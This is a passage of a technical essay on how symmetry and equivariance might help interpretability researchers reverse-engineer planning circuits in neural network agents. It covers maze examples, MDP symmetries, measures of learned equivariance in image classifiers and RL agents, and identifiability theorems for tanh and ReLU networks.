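# Using symmetry and equivariance to reverse-engineer planning in neural network agents

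## What do symmetry and equivariance mean, and what does it take to reverse-engineer an agent?

A neural network agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and uses a neural network to choose an action. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until it chooses well. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, and in most cases nobody knows what it is. Researchers have examined the internals of a few such agents and found that the network plans, working out later moves before it makes the present one. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover procedures like this from the weights and from the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that this work has historically taken a great deal of manual effort, typically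 on models smaller than those at the frontier.

Symmetry may make a network easier to reverse-engineer. Finding a route through a building is the same problem when the floor plan is rotated. If a network handles the rotated plan with rotated copies of the same mechanism, then explaining one copy should explain most of how the others work. Whether this works depends on several ideas that sound similar but differ in practice.

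### A maze and its rotations

In a three-by-three maze, an agent stands in the south-west corner, the exit is in the north-west corner, and a wall fills the square between them. The shortest route around the wall is east, north, north, west. If we rotate the whole maze a quarter turn anticlockwise, the agent is in the south-east corner, the exit is in the south-west corner, and the wall is still between them. The shortest route is now north, west, west, south. We can find this route without solving the second maze, because the quarter turn changes east into north, north into west and west into south, and applying it to each move of the old route gives the new one.

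A group is a set of transformations in which composing any two members gives another member, the grouping of a longer composition does not matter, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form the group C4. Adding the square's four reflections gives D4, which has eight members.

A group action is a rule for what each member of the group does to some kind of object. The identity must leave every object unchanged, and acting with h and then with g must give the same result as acting once with their composite gh. One group can act on several kinds of object. In the maze, a quarter turn rotates squares about the centre and changes the compass direction of moves.

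The orbit of an object is the set of everything the group's transformations turn it into. The maze above has an orbit of four mazes under C4 and eight under D4. An orbit can be smaller than the group. The move "north" has an orbit of only four moves even under D4, because the left-right reflection leaves it unchanged.

A function f is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, so f(g·x) = f(x). The length of the shortest route is invariant, at four moves in every version of the maze. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly, so f(g·x) = g·f(x). The route is equivariant. In the equivariance equation, the g on the left acts on mazes and the g on the right acts on routes, so a claim of equivariance must specify how the group acts on the outputs. Invariance is the special case in which the group leaves every output unchanged.

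### When a task has a symmetry

The maze is also a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a task for an agent. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states, here everything on the board: the walls, the exit and the agent's position;
- a set of actions, here the four moves;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), say 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise;
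- a discount factor, which when set below 1 makes later reward worth less, so that short routes beat long ones.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

A task symmetry is a transformation of states and actions together that leaves the transitions and rewards unchanged. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, write it as a pair of conditions, which in slightly simplified notation are

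R(s, a) = R(g·s, g·a)

T(s′ | s, a) = T(g·s′ | g·s, g·a)

for every state, action and member of the group. Their running example is a pole balanced on a cart, where a pole falling to the left calls for the mirror image of the response to a pole falling to the right. The states and the actions have to change together. Turn the maze without turning the moves, and the old first step, east, runs the agent into the outer wall.

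The walls have to rotate with the agent, because a maze is rarely symmetric and rotating only the agent's position about the centre gives a different problem. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use a rotated map like the one above to motivate their path planners in *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions*. Since the walls differ between the two maps, they treat rotation as a relation between two MDPs, one for each map, rather than as a symmetry within either. If the walls are part of the state, as in the list above, all the rotated maps belong to one large MDP, and rotation is a symmetry of that MDP.

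We expect the policy to be equivariant because every sequence of moves from a state s has a counterpart from g·s with the same probabilities and rewards. The best return available after taking a in s therefore equals the best return available after taking g·a in g·s, so if a is a best move in s, g·a is a best move in g·s. Van der Pol and colleagues reach the same conclusion by collapsing each orbit of state-action pairs into a single abstract pair, solving the resulting smaller MDP, and copying the solution back to the original MDP.

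A task symmetry guarantees that some optimal policy is equivariant, but the trained policy may not be, even if it is optimal, because several moves can be equally good. For example, an agent in the south-west corner of an empty room with the exit in the north-east corner can start north or east equally well. After the room is turned a quarter turn anticlockwise, north and west are equally good. An agent that starts north in both rooms acts optimally but is not equivariant, because the rotation turns north into west. Van der Pol and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the probability evenly among equivalent moves, but ordinary training does not require an even split.

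### Taking a network apart

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a repeated cycle of three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Single neurons are a poor choice of parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for features instead. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "there is a wall to the north", usually as a direction in the space of activations. Sharkey and colleagues admit that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

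Researchers use two kinds of tool to find and test these parts. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. A causal intervention changes an activation or a weight and observes the effect on behaviour. The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes an activation, often by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the activation from another run. For instance, a researcher could run the network on the original maze, patch in activations from its run on the rotated maze, and see whether the agent now sets off north.

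Researchers who propose a circuit usually check that it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on the task, that it contains nothing unnecessary, and that it leaves out nothing important. A stricter test is to build a replacement for the circuit by hand, using only the explanation, and see whether the network still works.

### What counts as a planning circuit

A planning circuit represents future actions or states and uses them to choose the present action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It uses a slightly stricter definition of a planner, under which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

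This has to be adapted for language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require that an internal representation of a later word both cause the model to write that word and shape the words leading up to it. One of their prompts describes someone who handles financial records, and the text ends just before "a" or "an". At that point, features for "accountant" are active in the model Qwen-3 14B and push it towards "an". Deleting such features makes the model worse at choosing "an".

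Both definitions require causal evidence, which a successful probe does not provide. Suppose a probe reads "east, north, north, west" from the activations of a maze-solving network. The network may have computed the route without using it. Or the probe may have solved the maze itself, since the positions of the walls are in the activations too. Bush and colleagues control for the second possibility by training the same kind of probe on the raw board. Hanna and Ameisen add the case of a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

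Probes can read information in a network's activations that the network barely uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and examined the activations at the line break, before the second line began. In the largest models of all three families they tested, probes could read the coming rhyme there. Ma and Rui then replaced the line-break activations with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The swap had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. The patching experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is rough (95% interval 48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is far larger than that uncertainty.

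*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examines a case closer to the maze, a small recurrent network that fills in Sudokus and draws paths through 30 × 30 mazes. By the network's final step, probes could read facts such as whether the path was valid, with about 90% accuracy. Deleting the directions that the probes had found did no more damage than deleting random ones. The network still used a representation of the path, but it wasn't confined to those directions. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced one of the network's two internal states with the corresponding state from another maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onward. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which seems right given results like these.

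### One explanation per orbit

The symmetry hypothesis is that if parts of a network are transformed copies of one another, a researcher needs to explain only one part per orbit. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares this to reading a computer program in which the same function appears many times. A reader who notices the repetition needs to read the function only once.

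Suppose one layer of a maze-solving network has four features, one for each direction in which the agent might later leave a square, and the next layer has four more of the same kind, with sixteen connections between the layers. If the network respects rotation, the connection from feature a to feature b matches the connection from g·a to g·b for every rotation g in C4. The sixteen connections then fall into four orbits of four, according to whether they link a feature to the next-layer feature for the same direction, the opposite direction, the direction a quarter turn to the left, or the direction a quarter turn to the right. This leaves four kinds of connection to explain. If the network also respects reflections, left and right become the same case, leaving three.

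The example also shows that the gain is limited. An orbit cannot have more members than the group, so C4 can cut the work by a factor of four at most and D4 by a factor of eight. Translation can cut it far more on a large image, but ordinary convolutional networks already exploit translation by applying the same weights at every position, which leaves rotations and reflections still to be used. Olah and colleagues credit this weight sharing with reducing tens of thousands of shifted copies of each visual feature to one, and they think it was a key part of what made reverse engineering an image classifier plausible for them.

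Symmetry in a network can be imposed or learned. Imposed symmetry is equivariance that the architecture guarantees, usually by tying weights. Learned symmetry is exact or approximate equivariance that a network acquires in training, though its architecture doesn't require it. The hypothesis raises three questions, and the answers may differ for imposed and learned symmetry.

1. Do the copies exist? Symmetric behaviour alone does not settle this, since Olah and colleagues point out that a network can be equivariant in many ways without containing transformed versions of its neurons.
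2. Are the copies exact? One unit may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, and an explanation carried over from its siblings would miss that. The empty room gives a reason to expect such exceptions in agents in particular, because an agent can break ties lopsidedly at no cost.
3. Does finding the copies cost less than it saves? In the image classifier, Olah and colleagues had to pore over neurons to assemble the families.

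Part of the difficulty in the third question comes from parameter symmetries, which are changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) writes this as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x. Parameter symmetries act on the weights and leave the input fixed, whereas task symmetries act on states and actions and don't depend on the network. The most common parameter symmetry is reordering the neurons of a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. In a plain multilayer network, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a layer of n neurons allows n! such orderings, and the counts multiply across layers. A single layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings.

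When a network has learned its symmetry, a neuron's position in its layer doesn't show which other neurons are its rotated copies. Researchers have to match neurons by what they do, for example by rotating the maze and checking which neuron responds in place of the first. This matching has to take fairly little work, because it reduces the rest of the analysis by at most a factor of four or eight.

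## What symmetries do trained networks learn without being told to?

The idea that symmetry can simplify a circuit comes from work on image recognition. While reverse-engineering InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs, Olah and colleagues noticed that many of its neurons were transformed copies of one another. Convolution accounts for shifted copies, but the network learned the rotated, enlarged and mirrored ones in training, though nothing in its architecture required them. Olah and colleagues saw at least some of these learned copies in every network trained on natural images that they had studied.

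### Copies inside an image classifier

The clearest family consists of ten neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. To check that they are rotated copies of one another, a researcher rotates images that make one neuron fire and sees whether the others fire in turn. Line detectors form a similar family, but their orientations repeat after half a turn because a line looks the same upside down. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers, and colour detectors come in many hues.

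In the middle layers, mirrored pairs largely replace rotated copies. For example, one detector responds to dog snouts pointing left and another to snouts pointing right. We would roughly expect this if the symmetries come from the data, because edges occur at every angle in photographs, while dogs face both ways but are seldom upside down.

The weights that connect these neurons are copies too, and Olah and colleagues describe three kinds of circuit in which this happens.

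In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, features without an orientation feed into features that have one. For example, one group of neurons responds to fine texture and another to coarse texture. A "high-low frequency" detector is excited by the fine-texture neurons on one side of a point and the coarse-texture neurons on the other, so it fires when the texture changes from fine to coarse in that direction. Other detectors in the family have the same pattern of weights, rotated.

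An equivariant-to-invariant circuit reverses this pattern. Neurons that detect a green-purple boundary at various angles feed one neuron that detects a green spot surrounded by purple, and the weights again rotate with the boundary's angle. Deeper in the network, left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors feed, through mirror-image weights, a detector that responds to dog heads facing either way.

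In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, both ends have an orientation, so the weight depends on the angle between them. For example, a circuit might connect four early curve detectors, spaced a quarter turn apart, to four later ones with the same orientations. Each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. From one later detector to the next, the excitatory and inhibitory inputs each shift to the next early detector, and the spatial layout of the weights rotates by a quarter turn. The sixteen connections of the imaginary maze network fell into four orbits by the same rule. InceptionV1 follows this rule approximately, without weight tying.

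Olah and colleagues chose these curve detectors because their weights are clean and their spacing is even, so the average family is probably messier. Some families are missing rotated copies. Others, such as detectors for dog heads with longer and shorter snouts, vary in ways that do not form a group.

Olah and colleagues also worried about fooling themselves, so they tested whether the families would reappear in a network with imposed symmetry. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons came in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half were rotation-invariant. It learned counterparts of several families from the original network, including curve detectors and fur-direction detectors. This successful prediction supports their reading of InceptionV1. However, the network had "abysmal" test accuracy, which they attributed to not having tuned it, so the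 experiment leaves open whether a network with imposed symmetry can be both accurate and easier to understand.

### How to measure learned equivariance

Looking through neurons by hand does not scale, and a person who expects to find families may see too many. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the property with calculus instead. Rotate the input by a small angle t, run the network, and rotate the output back by t. If the network is equivariant, the result does not depend on t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it does change, starting from no rotation:

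Lf(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t · x) ] at t = 0

Here g_t is the rotation by t. The local equivariance error averages the squared size of this derivative over the data and divides by the number of outputs:

LEE(f) = E‖Lf(x)‖² / dim(output)

A classifier's output should be invariant, so in that case there is nothing to rotate back. The derivative also obeys a chain rule. If h is the earlier part of a network and f the later part, then

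L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

where df describes how strongly f responds to small changes in its input. The total error is therefore a sum of contributions, one per layer, each magnified or damped by the layers after it. Using this split, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid turns into false coarse detail that moves the wrong way when the image moves.

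Gruver and colleagues measured shift equivariance in 410 trained classifiers. The more accurate ones were more equivariant, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers, which have no built-in preference for shift equivariance. Changing the architecture to reduce aliasing improved equivariance less than using a larger model, more data or a better training recipe. They also trained a transformer further on randomly rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14% of test digits, while networks with special rotation-handling architectures misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%. However, equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike anything in the training set.

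The Lie derivative has two drawbacks for agents that act on a board. It requires a transformation that can be made arbitrarily small, but a board has only quarter turns. We must also know how the output should transform, which is a problem inside a network, where rotating the input may both rotate the activations and swap channels, as with curve detectors. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that a wrong assumption about how outputs transform can be badly misleading. The paper applied the local equivariance error to four networks that process point clouds. A network with guaranteed rotation equivariance got the worst score (1.00), and an untrained network that hardly responded to its input got the best (0.25). This does not undermine the comparison of whole classifiers, because their outputs should stay the same when the input is transformed.

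A measure that suits quarter turns comes from Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* For channel c of a layer and rotation g, it is

Equivariance(c, g) = max over c′ of corr( f(g·x)_c , g·(f(x)_c′) )

The method runs the network on the rotated image and records the activations of channel c. It then runs the network on the original image, rotates the activations of every channel, and finds the channel that correlates best with the recorded activations. If the best match is c itself, the feature is invariant, and if it is another channel, the network has a rotated copy. This automates the search that Olah and colleagues did by eye. However, it picks the match separately for each channel and each rotation, so a high score doesn't guarantee that four channels form a closed family.

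Bruintjes and colleagues applied the measure to a seven-layer convolutional network trained on one of three tasks: classifying upright digits, classifying randomly rotated digits regardless of rotation, or naming both the digit and its rotation. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance, so the network held rotated copies in separate channels. But the amount of equivariance was about the same for all three tasks, and differences appeared only in the late layers. Making the task symmetric did not produce more copies, which is a reason to doubt that the structure of an agent's circuits can be inferred from the symmetry of its task.

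### What increases it

Data augmentation, or training on transformed copies of the data, has the most consistent effect. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores each layer from 0 to 1 by how well a linear map can recover its spatial layout after the image is slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled. Training an 18-layer convolutional classifier on such transformed images raised this equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 in the deeper layers, and raised the invariance score of the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41. In a standard training run of 200 passes through the data, both scores settled within the first ten passes.

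These numbers don't count copies, however. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the SEIS equivariance score drops when a transformation mixes channels, as rotation does in a rotated family of curve detectors, even if the network is exactly equivariant. Their own measure avoids this problem by checking whether inputs with similar representations in a layer still have similar representations after rotation, without specifying how the features should change. It uses a similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance if the features transform by rotations or reflections of the activation space, but a score of 1 does not prove it. On the point clouds, the shortfall from 1 was 0.460 for an untrained network, 0.042 after ordinary training and 0.009 after training with augmentation. Augmentation also helped on most of the image and physics tasks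 they tried, but not on adding colour to grey photographs, perhaps because that depends more on texture than on position.

The type of augmentation matters too. Bruintjes and colleagues found that random cropping, which shifts the image, increased shift equivariance from the middle layers onward, while mirroring the images made no significant difference.

Sometimes the training data already contain transformed copies. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports on convolutional networks that add detail to simulated turbulent flow. Their equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, whether or not anyone rotated the samples. It fell more for flow in the middle of a channel than for flow near a wall. Random mazes are similar training data for an agent, because each maze is as likely as its rotations.

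Capacity also affects how equivariant a network's features are. Bruintjes and colleagues trained versions of one network with 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as many channels per layer, and found less shift equivariance in the wider ones. They suggest that a small network has to represent things economically and that equivariant features help it do so. The result is more convincing because their measure takes the best match over all channels, which should favour wide layers if anything. Gruver and colleagues found that larger models were more equivariant, but they compared outputs. In the width experiment, the final invariance was the same at every width, and the networks differed in their internal features, which are what matter for reverse engineering.

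The same distinction applies to architecture. Bruintjes and colleagues compared six large image models and found more shift and rotation equivariance in the intermediate layers of the convolutional networks than in those of a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network with neither convolutions over neighbouring pixels nor attention). However, the vision transformer had the most rotation equivariance of all the models after its final pooling step. Lin and colleagues also found that equivariance changes differently with depth in convolutional networks and vision transformers. In a 101-layer convolutional network the equivariance score fell from 0.94 to 0.51, whereas in a vision transformer it started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47.

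So a network's output can be largely symmetric without much symmetry in its intermediate layers, at least when the symmetry is approximate in both places. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that exact equivariance of the whole network implies equivariance in each layer, under conditions that trained networks meet only roughly.

### Why an average of networks is more symmetric than its members

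Data augmentation can make the average of many networks exactly equivariant, though it does not do this for a single network. Gerken and Kessel showed this in 2024 for infinitely wide networks, and *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of finite width. The argument pairs each network with a rotated partner.

1. Take a convolutional network with weights θ and rotate all its filters, which gives weights g·θ. The partner does to a rotated image what the original does to an upright one, so f(g·θ, g·x) = g·f(θ, x). This is not a parameter symmetry, because the partner usually computes a different function.
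2. Standard random initialisation is as likely to produce g·θ as θ.
3. If the training data contain every rotation equally often, the two networks have the same loss. Each step of gradient descent then moves them in corresponding directions, so they are still partners afterwards.
4. At every point in training, therefore, each network is as likely as its partner. Averaging the outputs over all possible networks cancels their individual biases, and the average is exactly equivariant.

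In the empty room, for instance, an agent that always starts north has a mirror-image partner that always starts east, so north and east are equally common first moves across the pair.

The proof also requires an architecture that does not favour a direction, which rules out lopsided filters. In an experiment with 1,000 small networks trained on rotated digits, the averaged prediction with symmetric filters agreed across 3.97 of the 4 rotations of a test digit. On photographs, which were not part of the training data, the figure was 3.89. With lopsided filters, the figures dropped to 3.91 for digits and 3.66 for photographs. Even the symmetric filters fall slightly short of 4 because an average over finitely many networks is only approximately symmetric. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) later derived the ensemble result as a special case of a more general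 framework.

This result is little help to a researcher who wants to understand one agent. The symmetry holds for the ensemble's average, and a single member's deviations from it may depend only on its random starting weights. The proof also assumes a fixed distribution of training data, while a reinforcement-learning agent's data changes as its policy changes.

### Evidence from agents

Most of these measurements come from image classifiers, and several are years old. There is less evidence on agents, and most of the early work used board games. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) notes that some filters of a move-predicting network became symmetric without weight tying. DeepMind's later Go program, AlphaGo Zero, did not rely on learned symmetry and instead applied a random rotation or reflection to each position before the network evaluated it during search,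 so that directional biases would average out. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which used neither these random transformations nor augmented data. AlphaZero still overtook AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version of the program, after eight hours of training, so a program can evidently learn to play a symmetric game well without being given the symmetry.

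An agent can play at a superhuman level without fully respecting a symmetry of its game. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. Rotating or reflecting a chess position doesn't change its value if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. The paper generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, across transformed boards. The largest difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and 0.25 in 0.6%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The engine had little reason to learn this symmetry, because pawnless positions are rare in master games and rotation is not a symmetry when there are pawns on the board.

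Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) believe their paper, *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, is the first to investigate which symmetries emerge naturally in standard reinforcement-learning agents. They trained two agents to navigate a maze in which reaching the goal takes six two-way choices. The two networks had identical architectures up to their output layers. One learned by DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, and the other by PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Both agents solved the maze.

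Halvagal and colleagues then compared the activations for pairs of states. States that were equivalent under a task symmetry had similar activations in the DQN agent but not in the PPO agent, where states with the same best action had similar activations instead. These two groupings overlap little. Of all pairs, 2.4% are equivalent under the symmetry and 30% share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are also equivalent. A third agent, whose training method estimates values like DQN but gathers data like PPO, resembled DQN, which suggests that the training objective causes the difference. The pattern also appeared in the pole-balancing task and the video game Pong, though the signal for mirrored states was weaker there, especially in Pong.

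The result is weaker evidence about circuits than it seems, because the DQN agent may have learned only which states have equal value. States related by a task symmetry have the same value, and Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this labyrinth, grouping states by value gives the same groups as grouping them by symmetry.

The other difficulty is that similar activations indicate invariance, while the symmetry hypothesis depends on equivariance. Suppose an agent has four features, one for each direction of its next move, and rotating the maze switches off "north" and switches on "west". This agent is perfectly equivariant, but its activations for the two mazes have nothing in common, so a similarity test would score it as having no symmetry. The PPO agent's low scores are therefore compatible with a full set of rotated copies, or with none. Any agent that solves the labyrinth consistently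 must have some equivariance, since 38% of the equivalent pairs do not share a best action.

As future work, Halvagal and colleagues propose a better test, which is to look for a single linear map W that turns the activations for any state s into those for g·s. Their present method also assumes that each observation has one set of activations, which is false for recurrent networks such as the Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues probed. Apart from work on that Sokoban network, nobody seems to have published a search for rotated copies of features inside a reinforcement-learning agent. The channel-matching measure of Bruintjes and colleagues would need little change for a convolutional agent on a square board, because a quarter turn maps the board exactly onto itself.

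## Does symmetric behaviour force symmetric weights?

We can test whether an agent behaves symmetrically by rotating the maze and checking whether its moves rotate with it. But explaining only one feature per orbit also requires the network to contain rotated copies of that feature. Symmetric behaviour might not guarantee these copies, because many different weights can compute the same function. For some kinds of network, a short proof shows that it does.

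### Two neurons that trade places

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = tanh(2x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ + 2x₂)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Swapping the two inputs swaps the values of the two neurons, but the output adds those values with equal weight, so it stays the same.

Let P be the matrix that swaps two entries. The first layer's weight matrix W₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the second layer's is W₂ = (1, 1). Each layer respects the symmetry separately. Swapping the inputs swaps the hidden neurons because W₁P = PW₁, and swapping the hidden neurons doesn't change the output because W₂P = W₂.

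Could another network compute the same f without such a pair? Parameter symmetries supply some alternatives. One is to list the neurons in the other order, which replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹. Another uses the fact that tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so we can flip the sign of everything entering and leaving the first neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = −tanh(−2x₁ − x₂) + tanh(x₁ + 2x₂)

When we swap the inputs of this version, the neurons trade places and also change sign. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* reports that, under known conditions that rule out redundant neurons, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. Every tanh network that meets these conditions and computes f therefore contains the pair, possibly with a flipped sign. The channel-matching measure of Bruintjes and colleagues, which looks for the highest correlation,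 would miss the flipped version because the two neurons' correlation after the swap is −1.

### Identifiability

A setting of the weights is identifiable if, for every other setting that computes the same function, exactly one rearrangement of the hidden units turns the first setting into the second. The permitted rearrangements depend on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Every activation function permits reordering the neurons, and tanh also permits flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so ρ(x) = max(0, x). It also permits rescaling, which multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ.

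In symbols, let fᵢ(x; θᵢ) be layer i with weights θᵢ. If θ is identifiable and θ′ computes the same function, there is exactly one rearrangement kᵢ of each hidden layer such that

fᵢ(x; θ′ᵢ) = kᵢ · fᵢ(kᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · x; θᵢ)

The rearrangement kᵢ₋₁⁻¹ undoes what happened to the previous layer's output, and kᵢ rearranges this layer's own output.

Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, argue that recoverable parameters guarantee that a network's hidden features can be interpreted. That seems too strong, because identifiability shows only that the features are not an arbitrary choice among many equivalent sets. They may still be incomprehensible.

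An idle neuron can have asymmetric weights even when the network's behaviour is symmetric. Suppose a network computes −2σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is its activation function, and has a second neuron σ(2x₁ + 3x₂) with outgoing weight zero. Swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged, but the second neuron has no partner with the swapped weights. Its incoming weights could be anything without changing the output, so the network isn't identifiable. Setting them to zero leaves a smaller network with one working neuron, which can be identifiable. If it is, the original weights are called weakly identifiable.

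### From the whole network to its layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues proved the general result in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. If a network as a whole is equivariant under a group G, and its weights are weakly identifiable, then G acts on every hidden layer in a way that makes each layer equivariant.

1. Choose a transformation g from the group. Absorb g into the first layer's weights, so that the new first layer does to x what the old one did to g·x. For a matrix, this means replacing W₁ with W₁g. Absorb g⁻¹ into the last layer in the same way, and leave the middle layers alone.
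2. The new network computes g⁻¹·f(g·x). Since f is equivariant, this equals f(x), so the new weights and the old ones compute the same function.
3. By identifiability, the two settings differ only by a rearrangement kᵢ of each hidden layer.
4. The middle layers kept their weights, so rearranging a middle layer's input by kᵢ₋₁ must rearrange its output by kᵢ. That is what it means for the layer to be equivariant. At the two ends, transforming the network's input by g rearranges the first hidden layer by k₁, and rearranging the last hidden layer transforms the output by g.
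5. Repeat this for every g. Because the rearrangements are unique, the one for gh must be the one for h followed by the one for g. They therefore form a group action, and four quarter turns return every hidden unit to where it began.

In the tanh example, g is the swap, step 1 turns W₁ into W₁P, and the rearrangement in step 3 is P. If the weights are only weakly identifiable, the same argument applies to the smaller network, and the conclusion also holds for the full one.

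The theorem also covers convolutional networks whose inputs rotate, as long as their weights are identifiable. In these networks, a rotation turns the filters and reorders the channels, which matches the rotated families in image classifiers. Shahverdi and colleagues note that their proof doesn't apply to Deep Sets, which process unordered collections, or to equivariant graph networks.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which rearrangement occurs. Under C4, four hidden units could form one orbit of four, two orbits of two, or four orbits of one. In the last case, each unit is symmetric on its own, so a researcher can't save work by analysing one unit and treating the others as copies of it.

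### Why ReLU networks are harder

ReLU networks have ways of being equivariant that tanh networks lack, largely because ρ(t) − ρ(−t) = t. Two ReLU neurons can therefore pass a number through a layer unchanged. Consider a network with these four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ρ(x₁), h₂ = ρ(−x₁), h₃ = ρ(x₁ + x₂), h₄ = ρ(−x₁ − x₂)

and these two outputs:

y₁ = h₁ − h₂, y₂ = (h₃ − h₄) − (h₁ − h₂)

The outputs are x₁ and x₂, so swapping the inputs swaps the outputs. But after the swap the first neuron computes ρ(x₂), which no neuron computed before the swap, even up to scale. The network is therefore exactly equivariant and uses all four neurons, but its first layer is not equivariant under any reordering or rescaling of the neurons.

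A tidier network could use ρ(x₂) and ρ(−x₂) in place of h₃ and h₄, which would make its layers symmetric, but that does not help a researcher who has to explain the first network. Moreover, as Ông and Bökman (2026) point out in *Inherent Trade-offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, some equivariant ReLU networks compute functions that no network of the same width with equivariant layers can compute.

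Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cause a similar problem. The function x₁ − ρ(x₁ − x₂) always equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so it is symmetric. The network that computes it has one hidden neuron, ρ(x₁ − x₂). Swapping the inputs turns that neuron into ρ(x₂ − x₁), which is not in the network. Shahverdi and colleagues leave skip connections out of their theorem.

In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) study when two ReLU networks compute the same function. They translate each network into a formula in a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Two non-degenerate networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when one formula can be turned into the other using the axioms of that logic. Some of the resulting symmetries span three or more layers, whereas tanh networks have only single-layer symmetries.

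*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that whether a network is identifiable depends on its weights, so a complete set of rewriting rules is not enough to settle the question for a particular trained network. Every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units has a whole region of weight settings that are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. But there can also be regions where no neuron is removable and the weights can still vary in other ways without changing the network's behaviour. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the general case for more than one hidden layer as unknown. So the theorem applies to some deep ReLU networks, but nobody has a general way to tell whether training has produced one of them.

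### What trained image networks do

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the difference between activation functions by training small networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some networks classified the images, and others, called autoencoders, learned to reproduce them. In the second half of training, they added a penalty for violating left-right mirror symmetry.

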